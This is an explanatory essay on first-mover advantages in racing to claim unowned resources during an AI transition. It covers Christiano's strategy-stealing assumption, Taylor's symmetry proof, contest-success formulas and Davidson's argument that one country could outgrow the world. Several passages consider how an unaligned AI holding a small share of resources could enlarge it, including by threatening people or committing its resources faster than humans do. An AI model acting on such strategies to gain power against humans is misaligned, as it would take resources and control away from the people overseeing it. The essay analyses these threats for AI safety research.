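# First-mover advantages in the race for unclaimed resources during the AI transition

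## What is unclaimed, and why shares were expected to carry over

Almost all the energy and matter that people could one day use belongs to nobody, and so do the industries that do not yet exist. Advanced AI could make much of this usable within decades. Companies, states and perhaps AI systems would then compete to claim it, and those who start early might have a first-mover advantage, meaning they end up with more than those who start late.

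In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which humans hold most resources and AI with other goals holds a few. He reasoned that humans should then expect to hold most resources in the long run. A race for unclaimed resources matters to AI safety because it would undermine that conclusion if speed counted for more than the size of a side's initial holdings.

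### How AI would bring unowned things within reach

The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting with human work to doing most of it. The turning point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes what might follow, beginning with research. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI effort rivals human effort, the total grows at roughly the AI rate. Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take roughly a 600-fold rise in total effort over those ten years. In their conservative scenario, where the largest training runs stop growing, total effort rises ten-million-fold. Even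 allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

In today's economy, extra machines eventually run short of people to work them. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how growth could speed up once robots remove that limit. Robot factories would build more robot factories, and the stock of physical labour could eventually double in days. Such growth is usually measured by its doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines, energy or output takes to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse work through a case in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are doing so, which doubles the stock about every two and a half years. A $100,000 robot that did the work of five people on $50,000 salaries would earn back its price in under six months, which makes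 a doubling time of months conceivable. For the fastest rates, MacAskill and Moorhouse look to biology, where fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week.

National economies have doubled roughly every 30 years in recent history, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the AI transition. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up by much. Whether they are right affects when anyone can reach the unclaimed resources, but not how much there is to claim.

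### The inventory

Sunlight is the largest source of energy in the solar system. At Earth's distance it carries 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, a constant whose appeal to futurists transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Solar power, from futurist speculation to business plan*, follows from Nikola Tesla to Elon Musk. Multiply it by the area of Earth's disc, and the planet intercepts about 170,000 terawatts. Multiply it by the area of a whole sphere at that distance, and the Sun emits about 380 trillion terawatts. Earth's share is a little under half a billionth. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give two-billionths, which looks like a slip for one part in two billion.)

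Humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That use could grow 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, before it matched all of that sunlight. It could then grow another two-billion-fold, or about 31 more doublings, before it matched everything the Sun emits.

| Doubling time | To match the sunlight reaching Earth | To match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 400 years | 1,300 years |
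| 2.5 years | 33 years | 110 years |
| 6 months | 7 years | 22 years |
| 1 week | 3 months | 10 months |

No real economy would keep the same doubling time throughout, and materials might run short first. Still, at historical growth rates the race for the Sun is in the distant future, while at the rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible it could happen within a working life. At any steady rate, half of the Sun's output would still be unused when the last doubling began.

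A Dyson swarm, a very large set of collectors orbiting the Sun, would capture much of the Sun's output. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) traces the idea to a 1937 novel by Olaf Stapledon, which the physicist Freeman Dyson credited when he turned the idea into a scientific proposal two decades later.

A swarm needs material. The planets together have about 450 times the mass of Earth, but most of that is in Jupiter, whose strong gravity makes it hard to extract. The asteroid belt is far easier to mine but has only about 3% of the mass of the Moon. Materials could also run short on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a hundredfold rise in energy use, supplied by current solar panel designs, would take about 20 billion tons of copper. Known and estimated deposits come to 6.6 billion tons, so miners would have to turn to much lower-grade ore or engineers would have to find substitutes.

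Orbits around Earth are a small resource by comparison, but people are already competing for them. The Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to own any part of space. In practice, an operator can file for orbital slots and radio spectrum with the International Telecommunication Union and keep the rights if it launches enough satellites by a deadline, according to Daily Maverick. SpaceX has proposed up to a million satellites carrying data centres, even though computing in orbit still costs perhaps three times as much as computing on the ground. Phenomenal World (2026) describes other applicants who never intend to launch and file for "paper satellites" to keep scarce slots from competitors.

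MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that spacecraft from Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies, with around 100 billion stars in each. Probes moving at 99% of the speed of light would need some 30 billion years to get to most of them. If these figures are even roughly right, our solar system contains a negligible share of the resources within reach. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accordingly holds that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system.

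Unlike all this, future industries and future computers have yet to be made. An early firm can claim the patents, customers, sites and know-how. Some of these industries already exist on a small scale. Manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year in early 2025, and MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what robots would cost if output reached a billion. The space industry makes up about 0.6% of the world economy (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, 2026), and most of that is support services such as communications and navigation. Industrialisation is a precedent for large gains from early entry. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House notes that the countries that industrialised first pulled away from the rest of the world, and asks whether AI will cause a second such split.

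Computing capacity is the resource whose future additions will soonest exceed what already exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to run AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would grow about 98-fold in five years, and someone who owned all of it at the start and bought no more would own about 1% at the end.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

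Christiano starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not the ones people intended, controls the other 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things humans like. This hope rests on a symmetry argument, which the researcher Jessica Taylor had used in a proof. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as large as the AI and as effective at gaining influence, each group should end up with as much as the AI does.

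The argument depends on the words "as effective", which require what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size must be able to do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is power or resources, such as money in the bank, whose use the holder can decide later. Flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI with a fixed goal could commit its resources at once without losing anything.

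The name comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then follow that same strategy. In the original argument, the first player steals the strategy, so it is a little awkward to use the idea to show that moving first does not matter.

Christiano gives several reasons for taking the assumption seriously. Crudely, the long-run outcome depends on what is physically achievable and how much weight different preferences carry. Agents' preferences carry weight today largely because the agents control resources. Gathering resources is about the easiest kind of plan to copy, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the proceeds into a human account. Plans that favour like-minded allies are harder to copy, but a group can do it if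 its values are at least as common as its rival's. A majority can therefore copy a minority's plans even where the minority cannot do the same. Humans might also do better than 99%, since they could agree to shut the unaligned systems down.

Christiano calls the assumption not really true but a good enough approximation, and lists eleven ways it could fail. If alignment proves too hard, unaligned AI will be able to use a quality of thinking that humans cannot safely use. An AI could threaten to kill people without being similarly vulnerable itself. More generally, an actor with fewer scruples or a taste for risk may have options that others will not copy. An AI may also care more than people do about the distant future, which Christiano regards as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics.

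In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value, and that people may fail to understand the strategy they are supposed to steal. Dai also separated two claims that readers tend to conflate. The first is that humans can obtain a proportionate share of flexible influence, and the second is that such a share would get them most of what they want. Christiano answered that he meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. The race for unclaimed resources bears on the first claim, which could be false even if the second is true.

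A race to claim unowned things is not among the eleven failures as such, and space appears mainly in a remark about timing. Christiano grants that settling space faster would bring more resources within reach, but argues that the total hardly changes, because astronomical events unfold over millions of millennia and human decisions shift the start by only decades. Ten years is one billionth of ten billion years. But his remark doesn't address how the resources are divided. A ten-year delay that reduces humanity's share of the reachable stars by a billionth could make one particular actor lose nearly all of them, if a rival gets to each star first and keeps it.

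### Proportional outcome, amplification and freezing

A little algebra shows why the division of new things matters so much. Call an actor's initial share *a*; this is the fraction of the world's resources it controls before the race begins. Let *c* be the fraction of the unclaimed resources it manages to take, and *R* the size of the unclaimed pool relative to everything people already own. If nobody loses what they had, the actor's final share is

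(*a* + *R* × *c*) / (1 + *R*).

Old holdings mostly determine the final share when *R* is small, but when *R* is in the thousands or billions, the final share is practically equal to *c*.

If a country has 60% of the world's resources and takes 60% of the unclaimed pool, it ends with 60% of the total, whatever the size of the pool. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, we should expect this proportional outcome. Forethought also gives a political reason to expect it. Other countries can see that a rival who takes everything will dominate them, so they have a strong incentive to stop it.

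Amplification occurs when the way the race works gives a claimant a larger final share than its initial one. Suppose the same country takes 90% of the unclaimed pool. If the pool is half the size of what people already own, the country ends with 70% of the total. If the pool is a thousand times the size of what people already own, the country ends with 90%. Likewise, Christiano's unaligned AI would go from 1% to about 20% if it took a fifth of the larger pool. Amplification requires something that lets an early claimant take more of the pool than its initial share would suggest. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) covers some possible sources of this advantage in the solar system, including scarce orbital slots, extra chances to learn from failed attempts, and the use of material found in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

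Freezing a country's share in place needs no such advantage. A country that normally produces 25% of world output might get ahead in AI and produce 90% for a time. Ordinarily, other countries would copy its technology and its share would fall again. But if countries claimed the solar system's resources during those years in proportion to their output, it would still hold 90% of those resources after losing its technological lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a precedent in Russia, which enlarged its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still draws much of its power from that land. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) addresses the related question of when an early lead in AGI stays temporary and when it reinforces itself.

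Freezing complicates Christiano's conclusion. The race is fair in that nobody takes more than a proportionate share at the moment of claiming. But a share that was 25% before the AI transition, which is when his example measures shares, would have become 90%.

The extreme case of both amplification and freezing is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Stone and colleagues put the chance that a first mover in space gets one at about 5%. They give about 10% to power in space mirroring power on Earth, and about 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still make up. This last case could end in either proportional shares or amplification, because a lead that others can make up becomes a larger final share only if the leader claims enough before they catch up.

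## The proof that a majority keeps its share, and how moving first breaks it

Christiano's symmetry argument draws on Jessica Taylor's proof about a simple game in which a majority can copy whatever a minority does. A race for unclaimed resources violates several of the conditions this copying requires.

Taylor first illustrated the idea with solar panels, in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. In the example, the Sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which. They buy panels that absorb the colour they expect. An AI investing for someone with no opinion can match what everyone else is buying. If 60% of the panels sold absorb green light, it spends 60% of its user's budget on those and 40% on the rest. The user then produces the same fraction of the world's energy whichever colour the Sun turns,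 so the AI keeps its user competitive without having to predict the colour.

In the same post, Taylor expected humans' share of the universe's resources to roughly match their share of power at the time of space colonisation, unless some catastrophe prevented anyone from leaving Earth. This treats colonisation as a single event, but if one actor starts years before another, there is no single moment at which to measure their shares.

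### A game with interchangeable players

In Taylor's game, *n* players choose their actions at the same time from the same list. The outcome can also depend on an unknown fact about the world, such as the future colour of the Sun. Each player receives a nonnegative share of a fixed total, and the shares always add up to 1, which is why Taylor calls it a unit-sum game. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else, so a player's share doesn't depend on which player it is.

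Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy is a rule for choosing its members' actions. The rule may involve chance, and members can all act on the same roll of a die. We can represent a country with 60% of the world's resources as a coalition of 60 players out of 100, where each player stands for 1% of resources.

Taylor's main result, Theorem 2, applies to a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. Whatever policies the other coalitions adopt, this coalition has a policy that gives it an average share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. The result holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

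To prove it, Taylor treats everyone outside the majority as one rival coalition, which has at most 1/*k* of the players. The majority forms *k* − 1 groups, each exactly as large as the rival, and any players left over can do what they like. Each group uses the rival's policy but makes its random choices independently. Since the rules are the same for every player, all *k* groups, including the rival, must have the same average share. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the rival gets at most 1/*k* on average, and the majority gets the rest.

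In Christiano's example, 99 human players face one AI player, so *k* is 100 and each human player forms a group of one. Suppose the AI claims a site in the north with 70% probability and a site in the south with 30% probability. If each human player uses the same probabilities, each of the 100 players gets 1% on average, and the humans get 99% between them without needing to know which site is richer. If we instead divide the same resources among 10,000 players, the AI has 100 players that can work as a team. The humans form 99 teams of 100, and each team follows the same plan as the AI's team.

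The majority does not have to be better coordinated than its rival, because people need to act together only within their own group. Taylor considered this important because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that required the whole majority to keep a secret might fail.

The guarantee is weaker when the majority does not divide evenly into groups of the rival's size. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one group as large as its 40% rival, with a third of its players left over, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the total. A coalition with 70% can form two groups of 30%, which guarantees it two-thirds. A coalition with 99% divides evenly into groups of 1%, so it is guaranteed its full 99%.

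### When a majority gets much more or somewhat less

A majority can get more than its proportionate share even in a symmetric game. In Taylor's Theorem 1, each player names a number between 1 and *k*, and the players who named the most popular number divide everything equally. A majority coalition can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. That number is sure to be the most popular, and outsiders can only guess it. With 51 players in the coalition, 49 outside it and 1,000 numbers to choose from, the outsiders together get less than 0.1% on average. A large enough *k* brings the majority's average share as close to 100% as desired.

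So no strategy can guarantee a minority its proportionate share in every symmetric game, even if it has 49% of the players. Markets that settle on a single technical standard are a little like this, since a firm that backs the wrong standard can lose most of its investment. But the majority in Taylor's example also has to keep its number secret, and Taylor doubted that a large coalition could.

A majority can also get less than its proportion. A counterexample that appeared soon after Taylor's proof has five players, who each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other colour divide the money equally. Two of the players form a coalition and always choose one of each colour. The other three can do nothing about it:

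- If all three choose blue, four players have chosen blue and one has chosen red. The pair loses one dollar and wins four, so the three lose three dollars.
- If two choose blue and one chooses red, three players have chosen blue and two have chosen red. The pair loses one dollar and wins $1.50, so the three lose 50 cents.

Swapping the colours makes no difference. Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns these payments into shares of a fixed total. The three players are 60% of the group, but they can get at most 50% of the total, even if they see the pair's choices first. Theorem 2 guarantees them exactly that share. Versions with more colours show that the guarantee is also exact for majorities of other sizes, so strengthening the theorem requires more assumptions.

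The three lose because only two of them can copy the pair, and the third always makes one colour more crowded. Something similar could happen in a land grab if claims lose value when too many claimants choose the same region. But the loss is small for a majority many times larger than its rival, and zero for the 99% in Christiano's example.

A country with 60% of resources could therefore end up with anything from half to nearly everything, even if nobody moves first. But symmetry does rule out an actor with 1% gaining much at the expense of a united 99% that plays well.

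### How a land grab breaks the conditions

Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources in a land grab depends on one's own situation, such as location. A miner's plan to "dig in the valley next to my camp" is no use to someone whose camp is elsewhere. Taylor suggests treating an action as a rule that turns one's situation into a plan, so that others would copy the rule "dig in the nearest valley". But it is often unclear which rule a rival is following, a problem Taylor left open. Even the right rule does not help if the only gold is in the rival's valley, so the theorem applies only if each group in the majority has a starting position about as good as the rival's.

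Moving at the same time matters more, because under the rule of first possession an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first. Suppose there are 1,000 plots of land and 100 actors who can each claim one plot a day. If they all start together, the land is gone in ten days and each actor has 1% of it. If one actor starts ten days before the others, it claims 10 plots alone and then about 10 of the remaining 990, for a share of about 2%. With a lead of 500 days, it would have 505 plots, or just over half.

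In this example, everyone works at the same speed and claiming a plot takes everyone the same effort, so the gain comes entirely from starting early. Its size depends on how long the lead is relative to the time the whole race would otherwise take, which here is ten days. At a constant speed, a 1% actor needs a lead 50 times as long as the race to get half the land.

A large actor needs a much shorter lead. If a country can do 60% of the world's claiming, a lead half as long as the race lets it claim 30% of the land before anyone else arrives. It then takes 60% of what remains, which brings its total to 72%. To get 90%, it needs a lead only one and a quarter times as long as the race. These figures assume that nobody's capacity grows. When capacity doubles repeatedly, a lead of a few doublings can matter much more.

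The theorem also assumes that the majority knows its rival's policy, which is not always necessary. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) covers symmetric games in which gains and losses cancel out. In these games, a lone player facing a coalition of everyone else can secure no more than zero, which is what it would get in a symmetric equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the coalition synchronises its moves, the lone player may secure even less. Zero in such a game corresponds to an equal share in Taylor's, so 99 players can hold the hundredth to 1% without knowing its plans, as long as they all play the equilibrium strategy.

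However, to work out an equilibrium strategy, the majority has to know roughly how rich each region is and how well each method of claiming works. Copying is useful because it doesn't require this knowledge. In a new kind of race against a secretive rival, the majority might not know the rival's plan or understand the race well enough to work out a strategy without it.

### A good strategy may exist and still be impossible to copy in time

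By Taylor's theorem, for any policy the rival might choose, the majority has a policy that does well against it. Everyone moves at once, so the majority must already be following its policy when the rival acts. It can't wait to see what the rival does and then copy it, though the strategy-stealing assumption is easy to misread as advice to do that.

Suppose the rival plans to start claiming land in January. The majority could keep its share by starting in January too. But if it learns of the plan only when the first claims appear, and then needs six months to build the same machines, it can't start before July, even if it copies the machines perfectly.

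The share lost to a delay depends on the length of the race. With 1,000 plots and 100 equal actors, an actor with a one-day lead gets 1.1% of the land, while one with a 180-day lead gets almost 19%. With a million plots, the race would take 10,000 days, and the 180-day lead would raise the early actor's share only from 1% to about 1.02%. A majority can therefore wait and copy with little loss when the pool is large compared with the speed of claiming, but not when the pool runs out before the majority can respond.

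Delay matters less for ordinary investments. If a rival buys shares in a profitable company, others can usually buy some later, though perhaps at a higher price. But once someone has permanently claimed a plot, others can get it only if the owner chooses to sell.

### Measuring the advantage of size

Timing is one way for an actor to get more than its proportion, and size is another. Economists measure the effect of size with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 for contests in which people spend resources competing for a prize. If each contestant puts in an amount *x*, then

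share = *x*^*r* / (the sum of everyone's *x*^*r*).

The exponent *r* measures how much more than proportionately a party gains from being larger. The economist Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the result can stand for either the chance of winning the whole prize or a fraction of it. The fraction makes more sense for a large pool of separate plots, and the chance of winning for a single valuable site.

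When *r* is 1, each unit of effort works like a lottery ticket. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes one way this can happen, where more effort means more independent attempts and the best attempt wins. A prospector who digs twice as many holes is then twice as likely to make the best find. As *r* approaches zero, everyone has the same chance regardless of resources, and as *r* becomes very large, the biggest contestant wins everything.

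If two sides hold 60% and 40%, the larger gets 60% of the prize when *r* is 1 and 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, when *r* is 2. For it to get 90%, nine times its rival's share, 1.5^*r* must equal 9, so *r* must be about 5.4. Size is such a strong advantage at that value that an actor only 10% larger than its sole rival would get 63% of the prize.

| *r* | 60% bloc against a 40% bloc | 10% bloc against a 90% bloc | 10% bloc against ninety separate 1% actors |
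|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 25% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 4% | 26% |
| 2 | 69% | 1% | 53% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.1% | 92% |

Nobody has measured *r* for a race to claim unowned resources. Even for war, Jia and Skaperdas found little work that estimates such formulas from data, though they report that Tullock's formula fits data on seventeenth-century European battles. They also summarise Rotte and Schmidt's study of battles since 1600, in which surprise raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points and better leadership raised it by about 45. Historians rated surprise and leadership after they knew who had won, which may have exaggerated the effects. Battles are also a poor guide to claims on unowned resources because they are fought over defended ground.

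It is also unclear whether shares should depend on the ratio between what the two sides commit. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which they depend on the difference. In one of his cases, the larger side's share is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.04*d*)), where *d* is how many more units it commits than its rival. If the larger side always commits 60% of the total, its share of the prize rises as both sides grow, from 52% with 6 units against 4, to 69% with 60 against 40, to more than 99.9% with 600 against 400.

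If a land grab worked this way, economic growth alone could turn a modest majority into near-total control. Skaperdas (1996) derived both formulas from basic assumptions in *Contest success functions*, so theory alone does not settle which one to use. Tullock's formula seems to better fit a race for many separate plots. If each side claims plots at a rate proportional to its resources, multiplying both sides' resources by ten ends the race sooner but doesn't change each side's share. The difference formula might suit a confrontation over one site, where a thousand extra machines could overwhelm the other side.

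### Merging and splitting

Under Tullock's formula, a coordinated majority can always get at least its proportional share. If *r* is greater than 1, it can compete as a single bloc. If *r* is less than 1, it can split into many small ventures and pool the proceeds, because small contestants get more for each unit of effort.

For example, when *r* is 0.5, a single bloc with 60% of the world's resources gets only a 55% share against a single bloc with 40%. If the larger bloc enters as two ventures, with 40% and 20%, it gets 63%. Its rival can split up too, but the majority always gets at least 60% if its ventures are at least as small as the rival's. The majority in the colour game could not protect itself this way because its extra player helped the other side, whereas under Tullock's formula extra effort never reduces a contestant's share.

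Designers of cryptocurrencies have studied the same problem, because the people who run the computers can easily pretend to be several people or join forces. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) compares ways of dividing rewards among them. If rewards are proportional to computing power (*r* = 1), neither merging nor splitting helps. Merging helps if rewards are proportional to the square of computing power (*r* = 2), and splitting helps if they are proportional to its square root (*r* = 0.5).

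*Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (2022) adds that the proportional rule, which Bitcoin uses, is the only one that treats everyone alike, pays out the whole reward and gives nobody a reason to merge or split. This suggests a test for other races. If competitors gain a larger combined share simply by merging, size gives them an advantage, and we should not expect a proportional outcome.

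### What a small actor would need

Advantages of size usually work against a small actor, but it can do well if its rivals are even smaller. When *r* is 2, a 10% bloc facing a united 90% gets only about 1% of the prize. But if the 90% is split among ninety actors with 1% each, the same bloc gets 100 / (100 + 90), or 53%. If Christiano's unaligned AI has 1% of resources and the rest is split among 9,900 human actors with 0.01% each, the AI gets about half.

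The ninety actors can prevent this without all uniting, by forming nine groups of ten. The contest then has ten equal blocs, and each gets 10%. Taylor used the same division into groups of the rival's size in the proof. Humans in the AI example would need 99 alliances of 100 actors each rather than a world government.

They would also have good reason to form alliances. *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) finds that in a contest with three players, two will ally against the third only if there are increasing returns to size. The weaker players tend to join forces against the strongest. If three countries have 50%, 30% and 20% of resources and *r* is 2, they get 66%, 24% and 11% when acting separately. If the two weaker countries unite, they get 50% between them. Even if they then compete over that half under the same formula, they end up with 35% and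 15%, so both are better off. Increasing returns to size therefore also encourage opposition to the largest actor, although an alliance helps only if it forms while there is still something left to claim.

A small actor can also gain by committing a larger fraction of its resources than others do. The *x* in the formula is what a contestant puts into the race, which may be much less than what it owns. Suppose the AI commits all of its 1%, while humans commit a hundredth of their 99% and use the rest for other things. Each side has put in about 1% of the world's resources, so when *r* is 1, the AI gets about half of the pool. Humans could restore their 99% share of the pool by committing the same fraction of their resources as the AI does, but they might not want to give up the other uses of those resources.

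Hirshleifer's framework can show how much differences in willingness matter. Suppose two equally capable sides can spend as much as they like, and one values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. Under Tullock's formula with *r* equal to 1, the keener side spends 64, the other spends 16, and the prize divides 80% to 20%. Under the difference formula, Hirshleifer calculates that the keener side spends about 66 and takes 93%, because the other side does best by spending nothing. If both sides valued the prize equally, Tullock's formula would divide it evenly, but each side would spend a quarter of the prize's value. Taylor's game does not account for such spending, since its shares always add up to the whole.

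A head start is the remaining possibility, and it works even if size brings no advantage. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) examines formulas that credit some contestants with a certain amount before they make any effort. Yu adds the condition that moving effort between two contestants must never affect a third. Under standard assumptions, this forces *r* to be 1, so nobody gains by merging or splitting, but it still allows head starts of any size. A land race with no advantage of size could therefore be very unequal if some claimants began early.

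A majority that overcomes its divisions or reluctance partway through the race gets at least its proportionate share of whatever is still unclaimed at that point. A majority that starts late has no similar remedy, because even perfect play cannot recover the plots that others have already taken.

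## Turning a temporary lead in growth into a lasting claim

In the race for 1,000 plots, everyone worked at a constant speed, and an actor with 1% of the resources needed a very long lead to get half the land. In a growing economy, each machine can help build more machines, so a much shorter lead might be enough.

In an August 2025 essay, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He makes two arguments, which he calls tentative. The first is that a country with a modest lead in output could pull further and further ahead. The second is that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns.

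### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries' relative sizes don't change when their economies grow at the same rate. The United States produces about eight times as much as the United Kingdom, and will continue to if both grow equally fast. This holds at any growth rate, so even if every economy doubled each year, each country could have the same share of global output as it does today.

Davidson's first argument therefore works only if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains why automation might cause this. Once robots end the shortage of workers, money can buy more of every major input. In standard models of research-driven growth, doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, because a larger economy also innovates more.

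Davidson represents such growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t),

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k is how strongly size affects growth. At every moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/6000. At first the leader grows by 1% a year and the follower by about 0.7%.

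| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader gains only seven percentage points in the first 50 years, and most of the change comes near the end. In year 100 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it must stop describing a real economy before then. How far the leader pulls away depends on how much growth can accelerate before it reaches physical limits.

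We can also measure the lead in years. The follower takes 50 years to reach an output of 60, where the leader began, and it stays 50 years behind. But as growth accelerates, a 50-year lead becomes a larger gap in output. Davidson gives a similar example. At today's growth rate of about 3%, a country with 50% more output than its rival is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings. The leader then produces 128 times as much as its rival, or more than 99% of their combined output.

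### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so the relevant size is that of a trading bloc rather than a single country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while all other countries formed a bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. With the same k as before, the American share would fall to 0.6% after 79 years.

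Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks a leader in AI might reach that share. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold increase in that ratio would give the United States about 73% of world output, and the same increase would give China two-thirds. Britain is a loose precedent, since it started from a tiny share and took four centuries.

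A bloc might already have a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. Recovering from a threefold fall takes about 19 months if output doubles every year, and about seven weeks if it doubles every month. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving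 to negotiate better terms. However, Davidson's example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output, and a country that had to replace ASML's machines might lose far more than the countries that kept them.

Outgrowing others could also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that some blocs might take the risk, and that others might use AI to make binding promises to stay together. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. A commenter on the essay doubted the last reply. Governments have had power over elites partly because they could draw on the population, and a population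 that had become poor relative to the owners of AI might not be much help.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

The remaining objection, which Davidson takes most seriously, is technological diffusion, the spread of technology from its developers to everyone else. Copying is usually easier than discovery, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the last century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Customers can also train their own models on the output of a model they rent, and engineers can take a robot apart to see how it works.

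A government could try to keep its firms' know-how from spreading abroad, but it would have to forbid sales that benefit both sides. If an American firm sells advanced robots to a German firm, both firms gain. German industry also learns something about making such robots, which reduces America's future share of world output, but neither firm bears that loss. Competing firms would therefore keep selling unless the government stopped them, and stopping them would make the country poorer in the short run.

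Davidson also expects much of the new production to take place abroad. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build the next generation there too. American companies might keep much of the profit, but the German government could tax the production.

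He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a bloc of allies might do so to outgrow authoritarian states, perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips. The leader in AI might not be the leader in industry. In their podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

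A forecaster who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, argued in the comments on Forethought's essay that technology would spread too slowly to matter. Leaks, espionage and reverse engineering have always happened at human speed. If AI makes one country's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to understand each new product, and by then it will be obsolete. Secrets would also be easier to keep, because few humans would know them.

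Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier has the same tools and more clues. The two mainly disagreed about whether other countries would have AI of similar quality in time. The forecaster thought that even a six-month lag could leave a rival's research about 100 times slower at the critical point. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow, but he expected the rapid improvement in AI software to run out eventually, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had years of growth ahead at that point, they could catch up. The forecaster expected industrial growth to overlap with the improvement in software, so that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry by the time the software gains ran out.

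How much a delay in copying a technology matters depends on how quickly the leader's output doubles. If copying takes six months, the leader's industry grows by a factor of 1.4 in that time when output doubles every year, and by a factor of 64 when it doubles every month. In an economy that grows much faster, copying can keep shares roughly stable only if it also becomes much faster.

### Claiming things before the lead disappears

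Davidson's second argument is that a temporary lead in growth could give a country a lasting advantage even if its technology eventually spreads to others. He expects others to catch up once the leader nears the limits of technology and stops growing. By then, a country that had risen to 90% of world output might have claimed 90% of the solar system's resources.

Suppose the country's share of the old economy falls back to 25%. The country ends with 47% of the total if the unclaimed pool was half as large as everything people already owned, and almost 90% if the pool was 1,000 times as large.

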